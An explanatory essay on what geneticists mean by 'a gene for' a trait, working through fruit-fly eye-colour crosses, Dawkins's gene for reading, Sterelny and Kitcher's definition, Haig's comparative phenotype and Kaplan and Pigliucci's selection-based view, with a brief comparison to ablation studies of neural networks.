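# What "a gene for a trait" means: difference relative to an alternative allele, with a comparison to neural network ablation

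## Genes, alleles and what a breeding experiment shows

In genetics, "a gene for" a trait is a gene whose variants are associated with variants of that trait, such as a gene for purple eyes in flies or for short stems in peas. Geneticists have talked this way for over a century, but it is less clear what the phrase implies. Hardly anyone who works with genes believes that one gene makes one trait, though the phrase, read literally, suggests it.

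The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, on which early geneticists did much of their work, shows why it is odd to speak of "a gene for" a trait. Positions on its chromosomes are named after colours that a fly's eye can have, such as *white*, *purple*, *pink*, *scarlet*, *brown* and *vermilion*. But an eye has hundreds of tiny lenses with light-sensitive cells, nerves and pigment behind them, and a fly needs thousands of genes to build one. Even the colour depends on many genes, and by 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory at Columbia University had found mutations at about 25 positions that changed it. If all 25 help make a normal eye red, it is hard to see why any one of them should be called the gene for eye colour.

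### The vocabulary

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909 and wanted it to imply as little theory as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* entry, he meant only that "something" in the egg and sperm helps determine a property of the organism that grows from them. He also distinguished an organism's *genotype*, its genetic make-up, from its *phenotype*, the observable traits that its genotype and environment produce together.

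Later geneticists distinguished a *locus*, which is a position on a chromosome, from an *allele*, which is one of the DNA variants that can occupy it. Flies, like people, have their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, so at most loci a fly carries two alleles, which may be the same or different. Each is the other's *partner allele*. The word "gene" can mean either a locus or an allele, which causes a good deal of confusion. "The *purple* gene" usually means the locus, while "a gene for purple eyes" means one particular allele at it. The *wild type* is the standard form of an allele or an organism, which experimenters use as their reference. A wild-type fly has red eyes, and geneticists write the wild-type allele at any locus as +.

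An allele is *recessive* if its effect shows only in an organism with two copies of it, and *dominant* if one copy is enough. These labels are approximate. A fly with one wild-type allele and one mutant allele at *white* looks red-eyed, but Lindsley and Grell (1972), in their catalogue of fly mutations, record that it has less red pigment than a fly with two wild-type alleles.

Two more terms describe how loci and traits do not match one to one. *Pleiotropy* is the influence of one locus on several traits. The mutant allele at *white* removes colour from the eyes, the three small simple eyes on top of the head, the sheaths around the testes, and the tubules that act as the larva's kidneys. *Epistasis* is the dependence of one locus's effect on the alleles at other loci. Lindsley and Grell (1972), in the entry *PURPLE [pr]*, describe the eyes of a *purple* mutant as ruby when the fly hatches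 and purplish ruby as it ages. If the fly also has the *scarlet* mutation, its eyes are orange; if it has the *brown* mutation instead, they are reddish brown. So "purple" is the colour this allele gives in a fly that is otherwise normal and past its first days.

### Red eyes and purple eyes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* entry describes a cross in which Morgan's collaborators mated red-eyed females with purple-eyed males. Earlier crosses had established that the females carried two wild-type alleles at the *purple* locus, which geneticists write as +/+. The males had to be *pr*/*pr*, with two copies of the mutant allele, because purple is recessive and would not have shown otherwise. An egg or a sperm gets only one chromosome from each pair, so every egg carried + and every sperm carried *pr*. All the offspring were therefore +/*pr*, and all had red eyes.

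These offspring all have red eyes, but if the breeder mates them with one another, some of their own offspring have purple eyes. Half of the females' eggs carry + and half carry *pr*, and the same is true of the males' sperm, so each of the four possible combinations has a chance of ½ × ½, or one in four.

| | Egg with + | Egg with *pr* |
|---|---|---|
| **Sperm with +** | +/+, red eyes | +/*pr*, red eyes |
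| **Sperm with *pr*** | +/*pr*, red eyes | *pr*/*pr*, purple eyes |

Three combinations out of four include a wild-type allele and give red eyes, so among 400 grandchildren the breeder should count about 300 with red eyes and 100 with purple. Gregor Mendel found the same three-to-one ratio in garden peas in the 1860s. The purple-eyed grandchildren have eyes as strongly coloured as their grandfathers', so *pr* has passed through a red-eyed generation without mixing with its partner allele. The breeder can check this explanation by crossing the red-eyed +/*pr* daughters with purple-eyed males. Half the young should have purple eyes, since the father can supply only *pr* and the mother supplies it half the time.

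This reasoning doesn't require knowing how a fly makes an eye. The ratio depends on the loci at which the two original strains differed. Both strains had working alleles at all the other loci that an eye requires, so every descendant inherited working alleles there too. Those loci were still necessary for making an eye, but they didn't cause any of the differences between flies in the experiment.

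A cross between strains that differ at two loci shows this. In a teaching exercise from the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, students mate flies that carry one wild-type and one mutant allele at both *scarlet* and *brown*. Of the sixteen squares in the table of combinations, nine give normal eyes, three give scarlet, three give brown, and the last, which has only mutant alleles at both loci, gives white. The same number of genes contribute to a fly's eye in this cross as in the purple one, but more of them vary.

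Morgan was relaxed about what the method left out. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, he said that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious, and that for breeding experiments it did not matter. Counting red-eyed and purple-eyed grandchildren could not show where in the body the cause of the difference lay. Such facts about development required other kinds of work. In 1936, George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi transplanted the tissue that grows into an eye from *purple* larvae into wild-type ones, and the eyes kept the mutant colour inside their normal hosts. That places the cause of the difference in the eye tissue itself, rather than in a substance that reaches the eye from elsewhere in the body.

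### What Sturtevant said, and what Waters made of it

Sturtevant (1915) explained in *The behavior of the chromosomes as studied through linkage*, his doctoral work in Morgan's laboratory, that "a gene for pink eyes" meant only "a gene which differentiates a pink eyed fly from a normal one". It did not mean a gene that produces pink eyes by itself, because pink eyes depend on many other genes as well. Haig (2012) opens his account of what a phenotype is in *The Strategic Gene* with this passage.

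Sturtevant was explaining a habit of speech. In 1994, the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters used the same idea to reconstruct what classical genetics (the science of Morgan and his school) had to assume about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his formulation the difference principle. It states that, in a particular genetic and environmental context, a difference in a gene causes a uniform difference in phenotype. "Causes" is a stronger claim than that *pr* and purple eyes occur together. "Uniform" means that the same swap of alleles has the same result each time, without which the breeder could not infer genotypes from eye colours. The principle specifies a context because the result can change with other genes. In a fly with the *scarlet* mutation, for example, the *purple* allele goes with orange eyes.

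Someone can therefore be entirely right about a gene for purple eyes and know almost nothing about eyes. Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, made this point in a passage that Haig quotes. He argued that if biologists could explain why each of two organisms has the form it has, they would also have explained how the two differ, but that a complete explanation of the difference may leave out nearly everything that makes either organism what it is. Lewontin meant this as a warning about gene-centred biology. One can accept his logic and still think that differences are worth explaining, and Morgan's group was trying to explain them in its work on heredity.

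### Why the *white* gene gives red eyes

Many loci are named after the defect seen in mutants, which makes this harder to keep straight. In 1910 Morgan found a single white-eyed male among thousands of red-eyed flies. The locus responsible was named *white*, so a fly needs the wild-type allele of *white* to have red eyes.

Geneticists name a locus after what they see in the mutant because a variant, usually a damaged copy, is what reveals the locus. As long as every fly carries the same allele there, crosses produce no differences to follow. The resulting names can mislead, as *brown* and *scarlet* do. A normal fly's eye contains both red and brown pigments, which the fly makes by separate chemical routes. Mutants at *brown* lack the red pigments, so their eyes look brown, and mutants at *scarlet* lack the brown ones, so their eyes look bright red. The normal allele of *brown* is therefore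 needed for red pigment, and the normal allele of *scarlet* for brown. The flies in the sixteenth square of the Bloomington exercise have white eyes because they have neither sort of pigment.

Flies with a damaged copy of the gene *eyeless* have small eyes or none. In 1995 biologists switched on the normal version in tissue that would normally become wings, legs and antennae, and well-formed eyes grew there. If any gene is "for eyes" in a stronger sense than Sturtevant's, it is *eyeless*, but even this gene works by activating many others, which must also work.

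It is easy to mistake what goes wrong without a gene for what the gene does. According to the science museum Exploratorium's *Mutant Fruit Flies* page, the *white* gene "normally produces the red pigments in the eye". This is a fair summary for the public, but the protein that the gene encodes doesn't make pigment. It sits in a membrane and helps carry the raw materials of pigment across. Losing the protein makes the eye white because those materials don't reach the place where pigment is made.

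### Difference-makers and contrasts

The purple-eye cross identifies what philosophers call a *difference-maker*, a factor whose change, with the rest held fixed, would change the outcome. Suppose a baker makes two loaves from the same flour and water, bakes them in the same oven, and leaves the yeast out of one. The loaf without yeast comes out flat. Yeast made the difference, and it is natural to say that the other loaf rose because of the yeast, although it would not have become a loaf without the flour or the heat.

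The claim also contains an unstated "rather than", which philosophers call a *contrast*. Using yeast rather than nothing makes a loaf rise rather than stay flat. If the second loaf had contained baking soda and buttermilk, it would have risen too, and the yeast would have changed the taste but hardly affected whether the bread rose. The yeast is the same in both cases, and only the alternative to it has changed. The outcome has a contrast as well. If someone asks why the dough rose in one hour rather than three, the answer may be the warm kitchen.

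Likewise, "a gene for purple eyes" means that having *pr* rather than + at the *purple* locus makes a fly's eyes purple rather than red, provided that the fly has two copies of *pr* and is otherwise normal. The allele that would take the place of *pr*, here +, is the *alternative allele*. It is different from the partner allele, which sits on the matching chromosome of the same fly. Some flies have orange eyes because their allele at *white* works only in part. That allele is for less pigment when compared with the wild type, but for more pigment when compared with the fully broken allele that gives white eyes. Richard Dawkins later explained "a gene for" informally through such comparisons, and in 1988 the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher turned the idea into a formal definition.

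The phrase "a gene for a trait" now has a counterpart in research on the internal workings of artificial neural networks. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, an *attention head* is a component that moves information between positions in the input. A *feature* is a direction or learned unit in a network's internal activity that researchers take to represent something. *Ablation* means replacing a component's activity with zero or some other value to see what changes in the output. If a model no longer copies a name from earlier in the sentence after researchers ablate a head, they tend to call it a head for copying names. They also speak of features "for" a behaviour, such as refusing a request.

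## The view that a gene for a trait makes a difference relative to another allele

The phrase "a gene for" mattered more to Richard Dawkins than to most biologists because, in his account of evolution, alternative alleles compete for places in the next generation, and an allele spreads or dies out depending on its effects on bodies and behaviour. He therefore wrote a good deal about genes for behaviour, and critics accused him of believing that genes determine how an animal or a person will act. In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins (1982) replied that they had misunderstood ordinary genetic language, and that geneticists who talk about a gene for a trait are always referring to a difference between two alleles.

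### The gene for reading

Dawkins and the biologist John Maynard Smith had recently debated two critics of sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour, in front of students. Maynard Smith gave a made-up example, a gene for skill in tying shoelaces. The audience erupted, because the example seemed to confirm that both men were crude genetic determinists. In the book, Dawkins used an example that sounds even worse, a gene for reading.

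Dawkins argued that there can be a gene for reading, even though reading takes years to learn, requires a teacher, and depends on a brain that a great many genes help to build. Suppose that some people carry an allele that damages part of the brain, so that they can't learn to read but are otherwise normal and intelligent, and that the condition is inherited like the traits in Mendel's peas. Geneticists would not find this very surprising, and they would call the allele a gene for dyslexia. The wild-type allele at the same locus, which everyone else has in two copies, is then a gene for reading. Dawkins argued that anyone who objects to this must also object to a gene for tallness in peas, because the reasoning is the same.

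Like the example of the two loaves that differed only in their yeast, the argument rests on the point that something very simple can make the difference between two states of affairs, however complicated they are.

Dawkins's allele is hypothetical, but there are real examples. Orgogozo, Morizot and Martin (2015), in *The differential view of genotype–phenotype relationships*, list about thirty, including a short stretch of DNA that regulates the *lactase* gene. In various human populations, variants of this stretch make the difference between people who can digest milk and people who can't, although digesting milk requires a whole gut, which the stretch doesn't build.

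Dawkins also said that the dyslexia allele would have its effect only where people go to school. In a prehistoric society it might have had no noticeable effect, or it might have had a different one, and geneticists living then might have known it as a gene for being unable to read animal footprints. Real alleles can also make a large difference to the mind in one environment and a small difference in another. Orgogozo and colleagues give the example of people with two defective copies of the gene for phenylalanine hydroxylase, an enzyme that breaks down a component of dietary protein. In countries with poor medical care, these people suffer seizures and intellectual disability. In most rich countries, doctors find the condition at birth and prescribe a special diet, and people with the same alleles have normal mental development and a normal life span.

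So a gene for reading does not imply that reading is "genetic". Maynard Smith made this point about hair colour in his London Review of Books review of *The Extended Phenotype*. If one person has dark hair and another has blond, it makes sense to ask whether the difference is genetic or environmental, since it may come from a difference between the fertilised eggs from which they grew, or one of them may have dyed their hair. But he said it is meaningless to ask whether hair colour itself is genetic, because nobody has hair of any colour without both genes and an environment. A genetic determinist would have to believe that *all* differences between members of a species are genetic, and Dawkins did not. He concentrated on genetic differences because only they affect what later generations inherit, whereas someone designing a school system would have good reason to concentrate on environmental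 ones.

The argument answers the charge of determinism, but it does so by making the claim very weak. Dawkins ran into this problem when he considered an allele that causes total blindness. Such an allele also stops people from reading print, but he did not think it useful to call it a gene for not reading, because blindness is its more obvious effect. That is a sensible rule for choosing names, but it isn't based on differences between alleles, since the blindness allele makes just as much difference to reading as the dyslexia allele does.

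In *Inequality* (1972), the sociologist Christopher Jencks and his colleagues had described a more awkward case, an imagined country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. There, having an allele for red hair rather than one for brown makes the difference between a child who can't read and one who can. By Dawkins's rule the allele could keep its usual name, since red hair is what people notice first. But if making a difference is all that "for" means, it is also a gene for illiteracy. A teacher or doctor would learn almost nothing about how the allele works, or what to do about it, from knowing that there is a gene for reading in this sense.

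People may also not hear the phrase as Dawkins meant it. In *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, Dawkins (1981) complained that the philosopher Mary Midgley read "selfish" as a word about emotions, although he had defined it purely by effects on survival. He was entitled to use both "selfish" and "gene for" in a technical sense. But the historian Radick, in *Making sense of Mendelian genes*, points out that thoughtful biologists have been explaining for over a century that "genes for" is shorthand for differences. The idea that genes simply make traits has persisted anyway, and Radick puts much of the blame on courses that begin with Mendel's peas.

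### Sterelny and Kitcher's definition

Dawkins explained the phrase through examples, which left some things open. If an allele's effect depends on schooling, diet and hundreds of other genes, a critic can ask which schooling, diet and genes a geneticist has in mind. In *The Return of the Gene* (1988), the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher tried to answer with an explicit definition, which they built in stages, beginning with loci rather than alleles.

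They first separated a general characteristic, such as eye colour (P), from the forms it can take, such as purple (P\*). A locus can affect eye colour, while an allele is for a particular colour, such as purple or red.

On this view, the *environment* of a locus is everything else in and around the organism, including the rest of its DNA. A fly's *scarlet* locus is therefore part of the environment of its *purple* locus, as are the temperature and the food. A *set of variants* for a locus is any collection of DNA segments that could physically occupy it.

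They used these two notions to define what it means for a locus L to affect a characteristic P. L affects P, relative to an environment E and a set of variants V, if V contains segments s, s\* and s\*\* that meet one condition. In an organism with s and s\* at L, replacing s\* with s\*\* while keeping E the same would cause a different form of P.

The *purple* locus passes this test. Let s and s\*\* both be *pr*, and let s\* be +. A *pr*/+ fly has red eyes, and replacing + with *pr* gives a *pr*/*pr* fly, which has purple eyes. Sterelny and Kitcher expressly allowed s to be the same as one of the other two segments. They had to allow this to cover recessive alleles such as *pr*, where adding a second copy produces the change in colour.

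So far the result holds only relative to a chosen environment and a chosen set of variants, and either choice could make it trivial. Almost any locus could affect almost any trait if it held a strange enough piece of DNA. Sterelny and Kitcher therefore said that L affects P, without further qualification, if it does so in every *standard* environment with a *feasible* set of variants. Feasible variants are those that members of the species carry or have carried, and those that could easily arise from them by common kinds of mutation.

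They found standard environments harder to define, and offered a choice of two rules for the genetic part. The first excludes rare combinations of alleles at other loci. The second excludes a rare combination only when it affects some other trait in a way that prevents the usual effect from appearing at all. Their example was a fruit fly embryo that never develops a head. Alleles for eye colour cannot have their normal effects in a fly without eyes, but nobody would conclude from this that the alleles are not for eye colour.

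They again allowed geneticists to leave out rare environments, or to include all rare environments except those that seriously disrupt development. For the second option, they suggested counting an environment as non-standard if it would lower the population's average fitness (roughly, the number of offspring its members leave) by some chosen factor, such as a half. They admitted that the figure was arbitrary. The cut-off also fits badly with the reading example, since a society without schools need not have fewer children and would therefore count as standard, although no allele there affects reading.

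Only then did Sterelny and Kitcher turn to alleles. An allele A at locus L is for P\*, relative to a "local allele" B and an environment E, when three conditions hold:

1. L is a locus affecting P.
2. E is a standard environment.
3. In E, organisms with A and B at L have P\*.

In "relative to B", B is the partner allele, not an alternative to the allele in question. Sterelny and Kitcher mentioned it because an allele's partner is part of its surroundings and can change its effect. The alternative allele comes in through the first condition, not the third, since a locus affects P only if replacing an allele there with some other allele would change P.

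Under this definition, as Dawkins wanted, if an unusual mutation at some locus causes dyslexia, the mutant allele is for dyslexia and the usual alleles there are for reading. Sterelny and Kitcher added that the mutant allele might also make people faster at breaking numbers into their prime factors. The usual allele would then be for both reading and slow factorising. Since mutations at many loci might cause dyslexia, there could be many genes for reading.

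### The definition applied to purple eyes

Sterelny and Kitcher mainly wanted to answer the objection that talk of genes for traits makes no sense when a gene's effects depend on other genes. The stage about loci provides most of their answer. The stage about alleles is weaker, and recessive eye colours show where it is weak. The tests below, which Sterelny and Kitcher did not propose, apply the three conditions exactly as written to flies with *pr* and + at the *purple* locus, in ordinary laboratory conditions.

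| Allele | Partner | Eyes | By the definition, the allele is for | What happens on replacing this one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pr* | *pr* | purple | purple | with +, eyes turn red |
| *pr* | + | red | red | with +, eyes stay red |
| + | *pr* | red | red | with *pr*, eyes turn purple |
| + | + | red | red | with *pr*, eyes stay red |

The first and third rows are what a geneticist would expect. In the second row, though, the definition makes the purple allele a gene for red eyes. The locus affects eye colour, the environment is standard, and flies with *pr* and + have red eyes, so all three conditions hold. Yet *pr* contributes nothing to the redness, because these flies are red due to the partner allele + and would be just as red if *pr* were replaced by a second +.

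This happens because the conditions don't require that A be responsible for the trait. The first requires only that *some* replacement at the locus change eye colour, and the third only specifies the eye colour of AB flies. The definition also doesn't distinguish A from B. A fly with A and B is also a fly with B and A, so if A is a gene for an eye colour relative to B, B is also a gene for that colour relative to A.

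Sterelny and Kitcher also explained what it means to say that A is for P\* when no partner allele is named. It can mean that A is for P\* relative to standard environments and either *common* partner alleles or *itself* as the partner. The second option correctly makes *pr* a gene for purple eyes, since flies with two copies of *pr* have purple eyes. But under the first, *pr* is again a gene for red eyes, because nearly every partner allele in a wild population is +.

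They probably wanted both options in order to cover dominant and recessive alleles. A rare dominant allele shows its effect with a common partner, while a rare recessive allele shows it only with another copy of itself. But if either option is enough, *pr* is for red and for purple at once. The unqualified form gives the right answer only if the reader already knows that *pr* is recessive and so chooses the second option, and the definition does not supply that knowledge.

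A second difficulty arises when two alleles have the same effect. Suppose two versions of the wild-type allele differ by a single letter of DNA, and each gives red eyes with any partner that the ordinary + would. Under the definition, each is for red, whether it is paired with the other version or with another copy of itself, even though swapping one for the other would never change any fly's eye colour. The unqualified form gives the same result.

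It may not be a mistake, though, because "for red" could be short for a comparison with *pr*. Both versions give red eyes where two copies of *pr* would give purple. It becomes a mistake if someone compares the two versions with each other and still says that one of them is for red eyes, because that comparison has no other eye color to follow the "rather than" in Sturtevant's explanation.

The obvious repair is to name the alternative. One could say that A is for P\* rather than P′, compared with an alternative allele C, when AB organisms have P\*, CB organisms have P′, and replacing A with C causes the change. Compared with +, *pr* is for purple when its partner is *pr*, but is not for any eye colour when its partner is +. The two red versions are not for anything when compared with each other.

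But in the last row of the table, replacing one + in a normal fly leaves its eyes red, so in a normal fly the wild-type allele would not be for red eyes. To get the ordinary answer, one has to replace both copies and compare a +/+ fly with a *pr*/*pr* fly. The breeder's two original strains differed in this way, and Dawkins likewise compared people with dyslexia with people who have two copies of the normal allele. A full statement therefore has to specify how many copies change, as well as what replaces them.

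Another weakness of the third condition is that it covers only traits that all AB organisms have, while many alleles just change the probability of a trait. According to Orgogozo and colleagues, women with one mutant copy of *BRCA1* have up to an 80% risk of breast or ovarian cancer by the age of 70. Some of these women never get cancer, so under a strict reading of the condition, the mutant allele is not an allele for cancer.

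The statistician Shalizi avoids this in *Not Your Parents' Web of Life*, a review of Dawkins's book. He counts a gene as being for a trait if different versions of it lead to different distributions of the trait, such as a higher rate of cancer, in a given context of other genes and outside conditions. However, his definition applies to loci rather than to single alleles, so it replaces Sterelny and Kitcher's first stage but does not solve the problem about *pr*.

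Shalizi also considers two ways to drop the reference to a context. One is to treat a particular context as more or less fixed. The other is to count a gene as being for a trait if it makes a difference in at least one context. This second condition is much weaker than Sterelny and Kitcher's, which required an effect in every standard environment. It would make red-hair alleles genes for illiteracy everywhere, because they make a difference to literacy in Jencks's imaginary country.

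### Haig's phenotype and environment

Haig's definition of a phenotype includes the alternative that Sterelny and Kitcher's third condition lacks. He treats a phenotype as a property of a gene, where biologists usually treat it as a property of an organism, and defines it as the gene's effects relative to some alternative, which may be a variant of the gene or the gene's absence. Under this definition, a gene has no phenotype by itself, just as a town is not further north except in relation to another place. The alternative can be an allele that some organisms carry, or a hypothetical one that a biologist introduces to ask a particular question.

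His definition of the environment follows from this, and it compares two worlds, one with the gene and one with its alternative. The gene's environment is everything the two worlds share, and its phenotype is everything that differs between them because of the gene. The environment therefore includes the weather, the food supply, the cell, the rest of the body, and the other genes. It also includes the partner allele, as long as that allele is the same in both worlds.

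If the other copy of the gene is *pr*, the phenotype of *pr* relative to + is purple eyes rather than red. If the other copy is +, the eyes are red either way, so *pr* has no phenotype in eye colour. The two red versions also have no phenotype in eye colour relative to each other. Haig accepts that some genes have no effects and describes them as genes without a phenotype.

The definition also covers effects that appear in another body. Orgogozo and colleagues report that in the snail *Lymnaea peregra*, a single locus makes the difference between left-coiling and right-coiling shells, but the alleles that matter are the mother's. Replacing an allele in a snail does not change how its own shell coils, so on Sterelny and Kitcher's test the locus would not affect shell coiling. They would have to redescribe the trait as a trait of mothers, such as a tendency to produce left-coiling young. For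 Haig, the young snail's shell is already part of the phenotype of its mother's allele, because the shell differs between the two worlds.

The line between phenotype and environment therefore depends on the comparison. Haig applies this idea to methyl groups, small chemical tags that cells can attach to DNA and that can change how a gene works. If a tag is more or less permanent and passes faithfully to offspring, the tagged and untagged sequences are two alternative genes. If a line of descent switches back and forth between the two states, the switching is part of the gene's phenotype, compared with alleles that don't switch.

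Suppose that two stretches of DNA, X and Y, lie close together on a chromosome. If every organism has either both or neither, natural selection cannot separate their effects, and the two amount to a single gene. If X turns up equally often with and without Y, then Y is a variable part of X's environment. Most neighbouring stretches fall between these two cases, and Haig says only that treating them as one gene becomes more convenient as the association gets stronger. An experimenter who wants to know which of them causes an effect can break the association by producing organisms with X alone and Y alone.

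Some differences between organisms are not part of any gene's phenotype. If a frog loses a leg in an accident unrelated to its genes, the missing leg is not a phenotype in Haig's sense, though how well the frog copes may be part of the phenotype of many genes.

Social effects are harder to accept as part of an allele's phenotype. If a child gets extra lessons because of Dawkins's dyslexia allele, the lessons are part of the allele's phenotype, and the school the child would have attended anyway is part of its environment. In Jencks's country, exclusion from school is part of the red-hair allele's phenotype. Most people would call a school policy environmental regardless of what it responds to, and they would want to be able to blame the policy.

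Haig can reply that the *rule* belongs to the environment because it is the same in both worlds, and that only its application to this child differs. That is correct, but he still uses "phenotype" differently from what most readers expect. Haig says that his definitions are non-standard and that other frameworks may suit other questions better. Under his definitions, a phenotype includes everything that an allele changes, whether or not natural selection played a part.

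Haig uses a model of birth weight to explain why he needs to refer to genes, and not just to heritable traits that the environment favours. Suppose that birth weight is highly heritable and that heavier babies survive more often. Suppose also that the differences in survival come entirely from the mothers' circumstances, because mothers in good conditions have babies that are both heavier and healthier. Natural selection would appear to favour heavy babies, but the next generation would be no heavier than the last, because the alleles for higher birth weight made no difference to who survived. This is a good reason for insisting that "a gene for" is a causal claim, since an allele can be associated with a trait, and the trait with survival, without the allele helping anyone to survive.

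### When the alternative changes

A gene's phenotype depends on the alternative allele, so it can change while the gene stays the same. Haig illustrates this with a *selective sweep*, in which natural selection spreads a new allele from a single copy until every member of the population has it and the allele is "fixed". While the allele is spreading, its success depends on how its effects differ from those of the older allele it is replacing. Once the older allele is gone, whether the new one stays common depends on how its effects compare with those of new mutations.

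In an invented history of the *white* locus, the ancestors of today's fruit flies all had the partly working allele that gives orange eyes. Then one fly was born with a new allele that gave red eyes, and the allele spread through the population because flies with redder eyes left more offspring. While it was spreading, the new allele was for red eyes rather than orange. Eventually no orange-eyed flies remained, but now and then a fly was born with a broken copy of the gene, like Morgan's white-eyed male. Compared with a broken copy, the same allele is for having eye pigment rather than none.

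The partner should also be kept distinct from the alternative because it changes during a sweep. When the new allele makes up 1% of the copies at its locus and flies mate at random, 99 out of 100 copies of the new allele are paired with the old one. When it makes up 99%, nearly all of them are paired with another copy of the new allele. If the new allele is recessive, hardly any flies show its effect in the early stages, so selection changes its frequency very slowly. An allele can also have different visible effects when it is rare and when it is common. The human sickle-cell allele, for example, protects against malaria in one copy and causes disease in two.

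After the sweep there is no longer a single alternative, because new mutations differ from one another. Haig notes that some destroy a gene's function completely, while others make it active in a new type of cell or change how strongly cells use it. The established allele has a different phenotype relative to each of these. For example, compared with a mutant that also coloured another part of the body, the red-eye allele would be a gene for keeping that part clear.

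## The view that a gene is for what it was selected to do

If making a difference is all that "for" means, the sickle-cell allele is as much for anaemia as for resistance to malaria. Kaplan and Pigliucci (2001), in *Genes 'for' Phenotypes*, object that "for" normally implies a function, and causes don't always have functions. If an ocean current wears away a beach, nobody would conclude that the current is *for* wearing away the beach, even if scientists knew exactly how it did so.

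They accept the findings that Dawkins, Sterelny and Kitcher wanted to describe, but in most cases they would say that the gene is "associated with" the trait, a phrase they use broadly enough to cover alleles that cause it. They say a gene is "for" a trait only when natural selection has kept the gene because of that trait.

### Function as recent history

This idea comes from a long debate about what functions are in biology. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright with setting the debate's direction. In this tradition, the function of a part is an effect that explains why the part is there. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, gives the example of the liver, which stores glycogen (a form of sugar), secretes bile, and can house parasitic flukes. Storing glycogen and secreting bile helped the ancestors of today's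 animals survive and reproduce, which is partly why animals still have livers. Housing flukes doesn't help explain why there are livers, so it is not a function.

In 1994 Godfrey-Smith limited the account to recent selection. On his "modern history" account, a trait's functions are the effects that explain why natural selection has recently kept it in the population. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, describes the reasons for the limit. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, and bones because they stored phosphate, so an account based only on origins could give both the wrong function. Parts can also lose their functions. The ancestors of naked mole rats used their eyes to see, but mole rats' eyes have not helped them in that way for a long time.

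"Recently" is vague, and Griffiths proposed a way to measure it for each trait. The relevant period is long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, enough variants would have arisen for the trait to decay noticeably if it were useless. The period is therefore longer in species with fewer mutations.

Kaplan and Pigliucci apply the modern history account to genes. A gene is for a trait in a population only if its causal link with the trait explains why natural selection has recently kept the gene there. Ideally, they say, a biologist who makes such a claim would know four things:

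1. The gene is statistically associated with the trait.
2. The most important steps of the biochemical and developmental pathway lead from the gene to the trait.
3. Natural selection probably acted on that trait in the species' recent past.
4. This selection can account for the gene's persistence in the species.

A breeding experiment like the purple-eye cross supplies only the first. The third takes more than a plausible story about how the trait might have been useful. Kaplan and Pigliucci want biologists to compare related species with a known family tree. The fourth is separate because selection can seem to favour a trait without favouring the alleles behind it, as in Haig's model of birth weight.

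On this view, a gene can be for a trait even if every member of the population has both. That is hard to reconcile with the first requirement, because a gene and a trait can be statistically associated only if they vary. In many species, though, a biologist could test for an association by producing mutants that lack the gene and seeing whether they also lack the trait.

### Malaria and the FY-0 allele

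Kaplan and Pigliucci's best human example is FY-0, an allele whose main effect is that a substance called FY is absent from the blood. Without FY, *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria, has difficulty multiplying. They report, citing a 1995 book by Luca and Francesco Cavalli-Sforza, that about 87% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have FY-0. The allele is almost absent from populations with no history of serious malaria. Kaplan and Pigliucci think it natural to say that FY-0 is for partial resistance to malaria.

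The case does fairly well on all four requirements. FY-0 is associated with resistance, there is at least an outline of how it produces resistance, malaria is the kind of disease that affects who survives, and the allele is common roughly where that kind of selection would have made it common. But the geographic evidence is weaker than the contrast between 87% and almost zero suggests. Populations on different continents differ at many loci just because they have different ancestors, so an allele's geographic distribution doesn't show why it is common in some places.

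Kaplan and Pigliucci accept even FY-0 only tentatively. With plants or flies, biologists could disable the gene, swap one allele for another, raise organisms with the same alleles in different environments, or let a population evolve in the laboratory. They can't do these things with people, so the second requirement is only partly met. Kaplan and Pigliucci also doubt that anyone can ever be sure the fourth is met, because an allele may influence several traits and may have become common because of its effect on one that nobody has studied.

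Because this view counts only recent selection, a gene can also stop being for a trait. If FY-0 were so successful that *P. vivax* died out in a region, resistance would no longer keep the allele common there, and FY-0 would eventually stop being for resistance. Kaplan and Pigliucci think something like this has happened with the alleles that cause cystic fibrosis. People with two copies usually die young, while people with one may be highly resistant to typhoid fever, which could explain why the alleles became common. But typhoid has not been a major threat in most Western populations recently. If the alleles remain only because they have not had time to disappear, they are no longer for anything. They could become genes for typhoid resistance again if typhoid returned and selection began to maintain them because of that resistance.

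Genes can gain functions in the same way. An allele called CCR5-Δ32 gives some protection against HIV, and some researchers have conjectured that it became common about 600 years ago because it protected people from bubonic plague. If so, it was once at least partly for resistance to plague. It isn't yet for resistance to HIV, even though it helps people exposed to the virus, because HIV didn't make it common and hasn't kept it common.

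### Why there is no gene for reading

Kaplan and Pigliucci say that on this view Dawkins's hypothetical dyslexia allele is not for dyslexia, though it may be for something else, because causing dyslexia is not the sort of effect for which natural selection preserves alleles.

They also deny that the normal allele is for reading, which is less obvious because reading is useful. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, distinguish a trait that helps its bearers survive and reproduce from an *adaptation*, which evolved because it helped their ancestors do so. Reading helps people survive and reproduce in most modern societies, but it is not an adaptation. The human appendix is an adaptation that no longer helps in this way, because it evolved to house bacteria that break down cellulose, which people no longer need to digest. The normal allele in Dawkins's example presumably spread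 long before anyone could read, because it helped build a part of the brain that was useful for something else. On the modern history account, the allele is for that older use.

Dawkins could agree with all of this, because he never claimed that selection had favoured reading. Kaplan and Pigliucci do not deny that swapping one allele for the other would change whether a child can read. They disagree with Dawkins about whether this is enough to justify the word "for".

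Kaplan and Pigliucci's denial that the allele is a gene for reading could also become false. If readers left more children than non-readers for long enough, and this kept the allele common, it would become a gene for reading. Kaplan and Pigliucci think reading has probably never been under direct selection, but that is a claim about human history and does not follow from the meaning of "for".

### Diseases, new mutations and scarce evidence

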